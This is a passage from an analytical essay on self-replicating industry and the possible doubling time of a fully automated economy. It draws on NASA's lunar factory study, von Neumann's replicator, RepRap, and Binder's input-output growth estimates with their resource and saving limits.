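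Low unemployment is also a poor guide, because it depends on workers having other jobs to move to, as the human computers did. A weak job market wouldn't prove the forecast either, since a technology can ruin several occupations without being able to do every job. Today's figures are more useful for judging timing, and the slow spread of AI beyond software gives some support to later dates.

The construction boom also predates full automation. Companies are hiring electricians and builders for data centres because machines can't yet do the work. If robots could, a similar boom would need more robots, and its speed would depend on how quickly factories could make them.

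## Machines that make machines: what self-replicating production requires

A factory that makes robots, even if robots staff it, still needs motors, computer chips, steel, electricity and a building, and other factories have to make most of these. Robots can multiply without more human workers only if machines can also do the work in the mines, chip plants and power stations that supply the factory.

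A production system is self-replicating if it can turn a given set of inputs into a working copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. The definition has to specify the inputs because replication is trivial if they are complex enough. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, gives the example of a robot that replicates just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Of the more serious systems the report ranks, the easiest assembles copies of itself from finished parts, a harder one starts from feedstock such as metal bars, and the hardest starts from raw materials.

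### One machine or a whole economy

Musk's remark about Optimus robots making more Optimus robots could mean that a single machine copies itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated industry might grow, considers this unlikely. It finds it more plausible that a set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the set as a whole could make everything in it. No single machine would have to copy itself. For example, a lathe can't make a computer chip, but an economy with both lathes and chip plants can make more of each.

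The world economy already replicates itself in this way. Its factories make all its machines, including the machines that make machines, from ore, oil and other raw materials. NASA's team described an industrial nation as a self-replicating organism of people and machines working together. But the factories can't make the people. A firm that wants another electrician can order the van and tools, but the electrician takes about twenty years to raise and train. If a robot could do the same job, industry could produce electricians' work too, and the economy could expand without waiting for the population to grow.

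Spreading production over many sites also has practical advantages. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, a plan for building up industry on the Moon, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) point out that one chip plant could supply every other site and gain from economies of scale. A machine that copied itself on its own would have to contain a chip plant.

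### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

According to an old argument, machines can't copy themselves. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the second machine and the equipment to carry out that description, so the builder should always be more complicated than what it builds. And if a machine contained a description of itself, that description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

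The mathematician John von Neumann showed in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, how to avoid both problems. His machine has four components:

1. A constructor, which can build any machine from a set of instructions.
2. A copier, which duplicates a set of instructions without carrying them out.
3. A controller, which operates the other two in the right order.
4. A set of instructions describing the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not the instructions themselves.

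The controller first runs the constructor, which follows the instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine can't do anything yet because it has no instructions. The controller then runs the copier, puts the duplicate instructions into the new machine and releases it. The new machine now has everything the original had and can repeat the process.

The machine avoids an endless regress by using its instructions both as a plan to follow and as an object to copy. Suppose a workshop contains a photocopier and a blueprint of the workshop. A builder could use the blueprint to put up a second workshop, then photocopy it and leave the copy in the new building. The blueprint doesn't need to include a picture of itself. Living cells similarly read and copy their genes, a comparison von Neumann made himself.

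Von Neumann also showed that the instructions can describe an additional machine, which the parent builds along with its own copy. This matters economically because a factory has to make something besides more factories to be useful. The offspring can also be more complex than the parent. He thought that below some minimum level, complexity probably declines with each generation, but that above it, complexity can hold steady or increase.

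The scheme proves that self-replication is logically possible. It shows very little about industry, because von Neumann's machine floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of ready-made parts, so it doesn't have to mine, smelt or machine anything. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, adds that the theory also leaves out fuel, energy and repair. Von Neumann later designed a rigorous version in which the machine is a pattern on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. The pattern and its instructions took up about 200,000 squares, and no one ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. Von Neumann had a different model for how fast a self-replicating industry could grow.

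### Closure

Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and know-how that a production system can supply for itself. Von Neumann's model avoided this requirement by assuming a reservoir of parts. A system has parts closure if it can make every component of its machines, and materials closure if it can extract every element it needs from its surroundings. Energy closure means it can generate enough power in a form its processes can use, and information closure means it can control all of those processes. A lunar factory that made all its own parts but relied on operators on Earth would lack information closure.

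The system also has to make enough of everything, and quickly enough. A factory that can make every part of itself but produces only one bearing a month would replicate too slowly to be useful.

It isn't obvious that parts closure is possible, because the machine that makes a bearing has parts of its own, which require still more machines. NASA's team showed that the list of parts ends if and only if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. Suppose a factory contains 100 kinds of part and the average is one half. The first round adds 50 kinds, the next adds 25, and the total approaches 200. If the average is 0.9, the total approaches 1,000. The list does end for modern technology, since a finite set of machines in the world economy makes all the others. But the world economy is enormous, and NASA's team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines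 could be.

Falling slightly short of full closure can severely limit growth. Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes, builds one copy of itself a year and makes 95% of the copy's mass. Each copy then needs 5 tonnes of parts from outside. If suppliers can deliver only 50 tonnes a year, that is enough for ten new factories a year, no matter how many already exist. The table gives the number of factories at three levels of closure, with the same limit on outside supply.

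| Year | 95% closure | 99% closure | 100% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 56 | 164 | 256 |
| 10 | 76 | 264 | 1,024 |

At first all three double every year, because they need fewer outside parts than the suppliers can deliver. With 95% closure, growth then slows to ten factories a year. Raising closure to 99% delays the slowdown by about two years and makes the later growth five times as fast, but the factories can keep doubling only if the suppliers double their output too. By the tenth year, factories with 95% closure would need 2,560 tonnes of outside parts to keep doubling.

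So knowing that a system makes 95% of its own mass is not very informative unless we also know how fast the suppliers of the other 5% can grow. Suppliers that can grow as fast as the system don't slow it down, and it would make more sense to count them as part of it. Slower suppliers will eventually limit how fast the whole system can grow.

### Why the last few per cent are so expensive

NASA's team calculated what materials closure would cost on the Moon. For each element, the number of kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of machinery is

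(element's share of the machinery) ÷ (its share of the soil × the fraction the factory manages to extract).

Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, and the team assumed that a factory could extract 93% of it. If half of a machine's mass is iron, the factory needs about 4 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil. If 1% of the machine is copper, the factory has to process about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. If it extracts all the elements from the same soil, the scarcest one determines how much it has to dig.

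The team compared two factories, one with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s and a lunar one that used only 18. Full closure took 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for the first factory and 45 for the second, but 90% closure took no more than 14 for either. A designer can therefore greatly reduce the soil needed by replacing copper wire with aluminium, which is abundant on the Moon, or by importing the rare elements. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a more recent lunar design. Closure is easier with simple machines made from common minerals, though the design still needs some material from asteroids for full closure. Earth has concentrated ores, so the figures would be much lower here, but a machine that uses fewer elements is still easier to copy.

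Parts can be harder to replace than elements. NASA's team gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples of "vitamin parts", which a factory needs in small amounts but can't easily make. These parts weigh little, but the equipment that makes them is large and specialised. The balls in a bearing have to be very hard, and they have to be almost exactly the same size so that a few of them don't carry most of the load. The grinding machine that makes them also needs good bearings. A chip plant needs extremely pure chemicals, dust-free rooms and lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto silicon and themselves contain many chips. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, lunar industry has to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment before it can put up the buildings for chip production.

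Making robots more capable doesn't necessarily solve the problem of self-replication. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) notes that more complex systems are generally better at working from simple parts or raw materials. But the system also has to make the parts that give it those abilities, such as microprocessors for a robot or a high-energy laser for a 3D printer.

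### NASA's lunar factory

The factory that NASA's team sketched in 1980 would start as a 100-tonne seed, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. Robots would pave a platform and dig up soil. A chemical plant would separate the soil into useful materials, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The finished factory would measure 120 metres across, use about 1.7 megawatts of power and make another 100 tonnes of its own machinery in a year.

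That replication time was a starting assumption. The team picked 100 tonnes and one year as trial values, then checked whether rough estimates for each component were consistent with them. The components came to between 63 and 146 tonnes, which was consistent with the trial values, but the team called its numbers crude. The year is also a working year, and the report's growth table allows two calendar years for each one.

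If every factory built its own copy, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. If all the existing factories worked together on each new one, so that it could start contributing sooner, there would be more than 12,000. The machinery is equally productive in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how soon new equipment starts contributing.

The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but thought it might be cheaper to make 90–95% of the factory on the Moon and import the rest. It also allowed for people on Earth to supervise the factory or operate it by remote control. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that physics and chemistry allow such a factory, but weak evidence about how quickly one could copy itself.

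### Starting smaller and cruder

Metzger and colleagues wanted to land much less than 100 tonnes. In their plan, the first shipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, small chemical plants, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth control. This equipment can't copy itself. It uses poor alloys to make a second generation of machines, which have to be 2.5 times as heavy as the originals to do the same work. These machines make better ones, and the process continues for six generations. Earth supplies the parts that can't yet be made on the Moon. The lunar factories make 90% of their electronics in the third generation, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth.

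In the model by Metzger and colleagues, landing 12 tonnes over about twenty years produces an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. If the machines work at full speed and 41 tonnes are landed, the industry reaches up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. When they assumed that the lunar industry could never make its own chips, the shipments from Earth had to grow exponentially, for the same reason as in the example with 95% closure.

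The results depend heavily on printer speed. Commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of metal or plastic an hour. At the lower speed, a 300-kilogram printer needs 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous work, to print its own weight. It also has to print a share of the excavators, refineries and other equipment that can't print. At that rate, each generation could take ten years. The faster scenarios assume 0.5 kilograms an hour, and Metzger and colleagues suggest reaching higher speeds by printing moulds and casting the parts. If the machines have solar power 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large, because each generation has less equipment to build the next.

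The model tracks mass, power and time, but it assumes the robots are skilled enough to do the work. Metzger and colleagues expected that after a couple more decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Anyone who doubts that robots will be able to do all physical work will doubt this too. The study is more useful for answering a different doubt, that the first set of machines would have to be impossibly large. If the robots are good enough, a few tonnes of other equipment might suffice.

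### RepRap and laboratory robots

Hobbyists have built machines that make a large part of themselves. RepRap is an open-source 3D printer that prints plastic parts, including its own. According to the encyclopedia article *RepRap Project*, a model called Darwin printed a complete set of its plastic parts in May 2008, and these made up 48% of all its parts, excluding fasteners such as screws. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells's doctoral thesis on the printer's design, describes how assembling the set produced a working copy, which then made one of its own parts. The project's website puts the share at 70%, perhaps because it describes a later model or counts parts differently. The project plans for future versions to make their own circuits, but not yet their chips.

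People still had to buy RepRap's motors, metal rods and electronics, and put the machine together. In NASA's ranking, RepRap makes some of its parts from feedstock, gets the rest ready-made, and cannot assemble any of them.

RepRap printers still spread quickly. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. If they all descended from a single printer, the number doubled about every two and a half months. The need to buy parts didn't hold RepRap back, because a few thousand printers use a negligible share of the world's motors and chips. It would have held back a few billion printers. Fast growth by a small newcomer is therefore poor evidence that a whole economy could grow as fast.

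Researchers have also built robots that assemble copies of themselves, but *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) points out that these robots use prefabricated parts. Relying on such parts puts them at the easiest of NASA's levels. The paper adds that a practically useful self-replicating machine would need considerable computing power and highly sophisticated manufacturing. The fabric-handling robots in Chinese factories have a related weakness, since they still need people to run the whole production flow.

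### The first generation

All of these schemes assume that the first machines come from outside the system. A lunar factory would get them from Earth, while a system on Earth would rely on existing industry, whose human workers would build the first capable robots and the first factories for the robots to run. Forethought expects people to do much of the physical work under AI direction at first, with robots taking over more of it as they improve.

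Self-replicating production would be much easier to start on Earth than on the Moon, where the first equipment would have to arrive by rocket. Earth already has chip plants, mines and power stations, which together can make everything except workers. Robots could take over one job at a time, while people did whatever the robots still couldn't. The system would be fully self-replicating only once robots had taken over every job, including repairing other robots. NASA's team thought it highly unlikely that industry on Earth would eliminate all human involvement in the near term, because some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected.

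Even if the first generation of machines is good, later generations could get worse, like photocopies of photocopies. If every machine made parts slightly less accurate than its own, a self-replicating industry would eventually stop working, and the crude second generation in Metzger and colleagues' plan could never produce a better third.

The history of machine tools is strong evidence against this worry. In the 1770s James Watt's steam engine needed a rounder cylinder than existing tools could reliably bore. The bar that carried the cutter was supported at only one end, so the cutter followed the irregularities of the casting. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved this without an accurate cylinder to start from. He built a machine that supported the bar at both ends, which kept the cutter on a straight line even through a crooked casting. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a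 cylinder fifty inches across was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling.

Engineers in the nineteenth century used another method to make flat surfaces without a flat one to copy. They took three metal plates, rubbed them together in pairs and scraped away the high spots. Two plates can fit each other perfectly without being flat if one bulges and the other is hollow. But a third plate that fits the bulging one must be hollow too, and two hollow plates don't fit each other. Every pair fits only when all three are flat. Joseph Whitworth, a leading British toolmaker, made this method widely known in 1840, and workshops used the resulting plates to check and improve other tools.

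Von Neumann gave a similar example for computers in the discussion after his lecture. He imagined a machine that makes one error in every ten billion operations and has to perform a trillion of them. It would make about a hundred errors and be useless. If three such machines compare results after every step and accept the majority result, the chance of a wrong result falls to about one in 33 million. A factory can also build to a stored design and measure the parts against it, so a worn machine doesn't have to pass its wear on to the machines it makes.

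The process still takes time. Nearly two centuries separate Wilkinson's boring machine from the first microchips, and the flat plates depended on skilled workers who could judge by eye and hand where to scrape. Metzger and colleagues argue that lunar industry could go from machines like those of the 1700s to modern ones in a few decades, because people on Earth already have the knowledge and could send the components that are hardest to make. That seems reasonable for lathes and furnaces but less certain for chips. Even in their plan, the first chips made on the Moon are cruder than Earth's. An industry that starts on Earth can skip this stage because it already has modern chip plants, but it still has to build more of them as fast as it builds everything else.

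## How fast a fully automated economy could double

An automated industry has to expand its mines, chip plants and power stations together, so it can grow only as fast as they can together produce more of the same equipment. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimated this speed from government statistics on what industries buy and own, and calculated that a fully automated American economy could double in about a year with today's production methods, whereas doubling now takes decades.

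### One industry

Imagine an automated economy with a single product that can serve as raw material, machinery or consumer goods. Each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of raw material and needs k dollars of machinery, and a fraction d of the machinery wears out each year. After paying for raw material, the economy has 1 − a left from each dollar. If nobody consumes anything, all of this goes into machinery. Replacing worn-out machines takes dk, and growing at a rate g takes another gk. So 1 − a = dk + gk, which gives

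g = (1 − a)/k − d

Suppose the economy makes $100 of goods a year with $100 of machinery, uses up $40 as raw material and loses $10 of machinery to wear. It can add the remaining $50 to its machinery, so it grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year. New machines immediately help make more machines, so this compounds to 65% over a year. The economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

| | a | k | d | g | Doubling time |
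|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 years |
| Machines wear out twice as fast | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 years |
| Production uses more raw material | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 years |
| Machines run twice as many hours | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 8 months |

Running the machines for longer makes a large difference because the same machinery then produces twice as much, which halves k.

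A present-day economy could also put half its output into new machinery, but it would soon run out of people to operate it. Binder gives this shortage of workers as the main reason ordinary growth is so much slower. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces equipment that has worn out.

### Many industries

In a real economy, every industry has its own list of inputs and equipment. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables. They show, for example, how many cents of electricity go into a dollar of aluminium, and how many cents of aluminium go into a dollar of aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in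 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that production recipes stay stable for a few years, although the economy of the 1940s was not doubling every year.

When an economy has more than one industry, growth also depends on keeping them in the right proportions. Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines that never wear out. A machine in the workshop can build one new machine a year from one tonne of steel, and a machine in the steel mill makes three tonnes of steel a year.

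| Machines in the workshop | Machines in the mill | Tonnes of steel a year | New machines a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

With 50 machines in each, the mill makes 100 tonnes more steel than the workshop can use. With 90 in the workshop, most of them stand idle for lack of steel. The economy grows fastest, at a rate of 0.75 a year, with three machines in the workshop for every one in the mill. To sustain that rate, both industries must expand equally fast so that the ratio stays the same. An economy with hundreds of industries also has one best mix, because an industry that is too large produces a surplus and one that is too small leaves its customers short of supplies. Economists call the growth rate at the best mix the von Neumann growth rate, after von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

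In matrix form, x is a list of every industry's yearly output. The matrix A contains the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, K the capital goods it needs, and D the capital goods it wears out in a year. If every industry grows at the rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The right-hand side adds up inputs, replacements and new capital. With one industry, D is dk, and the equation reduces to the earlier formula. If all industries depend on one another, directly or indirectly, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one value of g and one set of proportions allow positive output in every industry. Industries that make nothing other producers need, such as toy making, are left out of the calculation. Because the remaining industries all grow at the same rate, their total output has the same doubling time whatever prices are used to add it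 up.

### The calculation for the United States

Binder used 398 industries from the 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set. Because industry couldn't operate without public roads, water systems and electric utilities, he added them to the capital that private firms own. This raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

If labour were free and plants kept their current hours, this economy could grow at 0.61 a year. At "emergency" use, where plants run round the clock as in a wartime mobilisation but with realistic stops for maintenance, the rate would be 0.85. The theoretical maximum, with no machine ever stopping, is 1.38. Binder expects robots to work at a level between the emergency rate and this maximum. The figures assume that a machine lasts the same number of years however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to use, the emergency rate would fall by only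 about 0.025.

He then subtracted four costs in turn. The growth rates in the table are for emergency use.

| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time at current hours | Doubling time with no stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 10 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 16 months | 7 months |
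| Construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Realistic saving | 0.32 | 26 months | 36 months | 15 months |

The economy has to build its own robots and computers, so Binder added them as two more industries. He assumed that a $30,000 robot body working almost continuously replaces about four full-time workers, who would together earn $280,000 a year. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages for physical work therefore takes about 10 cents of robot. Using Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, he calculated that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces 130 workers. This adds about 5 cents per dollar of wages. These sums are small compared with the cost of the factories and power stations that the economy needs anyway. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing,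 the growth rate would be 0.46 and the doubling time 18 months.

Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold allowance may not be enough. But the definition of full automation excludes the worst cases. By Binder's figures, a server rents for about $140,000 a year, while the 130 workers it replaces earn $9.1 million. If a worker's job took more than about 65 times as much computing as he assumes, people would be cheaper than the server, and the economy wouldn't be fully automated. In a reply to readers, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth severely, though he expects costs to fall too fast for this to last.

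In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Robot making accounts for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Because this economy mainly builds equipment, how fast it can grow doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters.

### Mining and energy

The reduction from 0.79 to 0.70 comes from assuming that mines and oil and gas wells need twice as much capital for the same output, because rapid growth would use up the best deposits.

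Copper is the scarcest metal that industry uses in bulk. Ore contained about 2% copper on average in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would take roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that miners would then be working ore with 0.37% copper. At ten times today's capital stock, the ore would contain 0.15% copper, and mining each tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much capital as it does now. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound within the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

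Copper scarcity would do little to slow the first few doublings. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took twenty times as much capital as today, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75, because this mining is a small part of the economy. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical equipment, although aluminium motors are about 1.3 times as large. Some rarer metals could be harder to replace. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader calculated that producing today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, and pointed out that electronics depends on gold. Manufacturers would have to use much less gold.

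Oil is a larger problem. People have extracted 1,572 billion barrels, about half of what is recoverable. Binder estimates that about 500 billion of those went into building the capital that exists today. Building the same amount again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned along the way. That would leave at most 800 billion, far too little to reach five times today's capital stock. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

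An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. With projected 2030 costs, and before any construction lags, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.50 a year for a grid powered entirely by nuclear plants and 0.45 for solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, even though he intends that figure to allow for the switch to renewable power. He also agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough. Starting from 0.45, his assumed construction lags would reduce growth to about 0.39, and realistic saving would then reduce it to about 0.2, so the economy would double roughly every three and a half years instead of every 26 months. A mixture of power sources would probably do better than solar and batteries alone, and their costs should keep falling, but 0.70 looks optimistic for an economy that burns little coal or gas.

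Growth this fast would also reach any resource limit quickly. An economy that doubles every 14 months grows tenfold in less than four years, so even enough resources for three doublings may run out before the end of the decade in which the growth starts.

### Construction lags

A half-built factory produces nothing. This matters little in an economy growing at 2% a year, but at a rate of 0.5 the economy is 28% larger by the time a machine ordered six months earlier starts work. To keep up, the order has to be 28% larger too. In the one-industry formula, a lag of L years multiplies the capital requirement by e^(gL):

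1 − a = (g + d) × k × e^(gL)

In the starting case of the one-industry economy, a six-month lag reduces the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.39 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.4 years to 1.8. The effect is partly self-limiting, because an economy that grows more slowly loses less growth by waiting.

Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because materials arrive throughout construction, the average lag is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to roughly a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Including the one-month and six-month lags reduces growth from 0.70 to 0.59 a year. The longest lags he tried were six months for equipment and two years for buildings, or about four years of construction. Growth was still 0.46 a year, but that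 figure leaves out the allowance for costlier mining and energy.

### Saving

So far, nobody in this economy has consumed anything. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard model named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against greater consumption later. The planner chooses a growth rate of

(g* − ρ)/η

where g* is the fastest possible rate. The discount rate ρ (rho) measures how much less the planner values the future, partly because a catastrophe might prevent it. The other number, η (eta), measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists usually put it between 1 and 2, and in a survey of more than 200 of them the average was 1.35. With η at 1.5 and ρ at 0.1, a maximum rate of 0.59 becomes 0.33, which is about the same as the 0.32 in Binder's table. People would then consume a little under half of output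 after replacing worn-out equipment, and their consumption would also double about every 26 months.

Saving has the largest effect of the four adjustments. It is also the hardest to predict, because it depends on what the owners of the machines want. If they reinvested only a tenth of the output left after replacing worn-out machines, the economy would grow by about 6% a year and take about twelve years to double.

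Binder thinks competition would keep reinvestment high. Suppose two countries start out the same size and can each grow at up to 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. The risk of falling behind is a strong reason to reinvest for a country that fears its neighbour's army or a firm that could lose its market. It matters less to owners who face no serious rival and would like to spend their income.

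### Other countries and two rougher estimates

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies report profits from elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look faulty. At current hours, growth rates for the other sixteen range from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France. Their average of 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years, matches the American figure, so the headline result does not come from a peculiarity of American industry. The most important country missing from the comparison is China, for which Binder couldn't find reliable data. He expects it would grow somewhat faster because its production relies more on labour.

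Davidson and Hadshar's research note for Forethought reached a similar answer from much less data. It compares the capital of American manufacturers with their annual output. The note gives the 2022 figures as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, which must be slips for trillions. The official figure for capital, reproduced in the data company CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, is $5.46 trillion. Manufacturers added $2.68 trillion of value, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025). The slip doesn't change the ratio. Manufacturers take about two years to produce the value of their own capital, although the note prints this division upside down. If they reinvested continuously, compounding would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years, before any allowance for wear.

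Some of that capital may not be physical. The Federal Reserve's *Net Stocks of Fixed Assets, current cost* (2025) includes software and other intellectual property in the national total, along with buildings and equipment. Excluding intellectual property would shorten the estimate. On the other hand, the comparison omits the capital of the mines, power stations and builders that supply manufacturers, all of which Binder's tables include.

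Davidson and Hadshar reduce their estimated doubling time from two years to one or less by assuming that AI management could make the same equipment two to four times as productive. They also expect running factories day and night to more than make up for the cost of labour. The gain from better management is plausible but speculative, and without it their estimate would stay nearer two years.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so earns back its price in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years, mainly because the robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A factory's cost might normally be spread over ten years of production. If the number of factories must double in one year, each robot's share of that cost is about ten times as large. They then remove the wages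 of engineers and office staff from the cost of a robot, which brings the estimate back to about a year. They put less weight on this method, and elsewhere in the note they describe the likely doubling time as a few years.

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting that they compare manufacturing output with capital, and both calculations use data from the same government agency.

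### Prices, recipes and bottlenecks

Figures in dollars can be a guide to the growth of physical production even if automation would change every price, because prices alone don't affect the growth rate. In the two-industry example, a machine takes one tonne of steel whether steel costs $1 or $1,000 a tonne, and the economy grows at 0.75 a year either way. Changing the price has the same effect as measuring steel in kilograms instead of tonnes.

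Averaging is a more serious problem, because a single industry in the table can contain very different products. Binder's table has 398 industries, but the data on how much capital they need cover only about 70 groups, so he also gives each industry the average for its group. His estimate therefore treats a chip plant as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than a loudspeaker factory. Averaging can hide a bottleneck, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate too high, since using finer tables raised the American growth rate from 0.54 to 0.61.

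One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the most likely bottleneck was advanced chips, whose production would be hard to double every year with current technology. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that it could compensate for slow construction by building more chip plants at once. The arithmetic supports him. If chip plants took an extra two years to start producing in an economy growing at 0.59 a year, chip making would need about 3.3 times as much capital, which the economy could supply because the industry is small. The reader still doubted that money could speed up such a complex industry, and suggested that the bottleneck might appear after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder acknowledged that his tables might not show the problem because they group chip making into a larger industry, and that he had not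 yet examined it in detail.

The method also keeps the recipe for every product fixed, which probably makes the estimate too low in most cases. The 2017 recipes suited human workers and their wages, and firms would change them once robots became cheap or copper became expensive. But fixed recipes make the estimate too high when each additional unit is harder to produce than the last. Binder corrects for this in mining, but his tables include no similar cost for running out of suitable land.

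The most important limitation is that this growth rate assumes the economy already has the right mix of industries. In the example with 100 machines, any machine could move between the mill and the workshop, but a real steel mill can't assemble robots, and an economy with 1.1% of its output in machinery can't raise this to 17.1% immediately. Binder responds with the turnpike theorem, under which an economy planning for the long term does best by moving to the fastest-growing mix and keeping it for most of the period, much as a driver on a long journey saves time by going out of the way to reach a motorway. The starting mix affects how long the move takes, which Binder puts at several years, but not the growth rate afterwards.

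### Possible growth and likely growth

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is right, and Binder presents the result as conditional. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He writes that they may be correct, but that their forecast is then about technology rather than economics.

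That goes slightly too far, because a forecast of slow growth could also rest on how much people choose to reinvest. Another reader asked who would buy all the output of an economy that doubled every month, since somebody would have to want a new car every other day. One reply was that the people who control the machines could use the output themselves, in arms races or projects to remake the world, which have no natural limit. The reader answered that these scenarios were unusual and not a normal extension of today's economy.

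Demand for ordinary goods could still support several doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. An automated economy that started at today's size and doubled every 26 months would take about seven years to grow tenfold. If people then wanted few additional goods, owners would have less reason to keep building factories, and growth could slow even with plenty of energy and metal left.

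## From today's factories to self-reproducing industry, and the limits on its speed

Today's economies mostly produce consumer goods and services, so an automated economy would have to build up the industries that make machines and metals before it could double every year or so. This would take several rounds of building, because the factories that make machinery also need machinery.

Converting existing buildings and equipment wouldn't speed up the build-out much. Binder puts the American stock at roughly $50 trillion, but much of it is housing, offices, shops and hospitals. People are still using most of these buildings, and a house contains little that is useful in a steel mill. Binder calculates that even if demolition crews could recover every component at full value, the build-out would finish only a few months sooner.

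### Starting with outside investment

A simple model shows how long the change might take. Suppose investors put a fixed share s of the existing economy's yearly output, Y, into automated factories. The factories reinvest everything they make, so their capital K grows at a rate g on its own, and the investors keep adding to it:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If the automated sector starts from nothing, then after t years it has

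K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Each dollar of yearly output takes c dollars of capital, so the sector produces K/c a year. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which means K/c = Y. Solving for the time gives

t = ln(1 + gc/s)/g

Suppose g = 0.6, c = 2 and the old economy produces 100 a year. If investors contribute 13 a year, the automated sector produces about 9 after one year, 25 after two and 55 after three. It reaches 100, doubling total output, after 3.9 years. The table gives the doubling time in other cases, all with c = 2.

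| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.8 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 13.7 years | 8.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.1% | 21.3 years | 11.8 years | 6.5 years |

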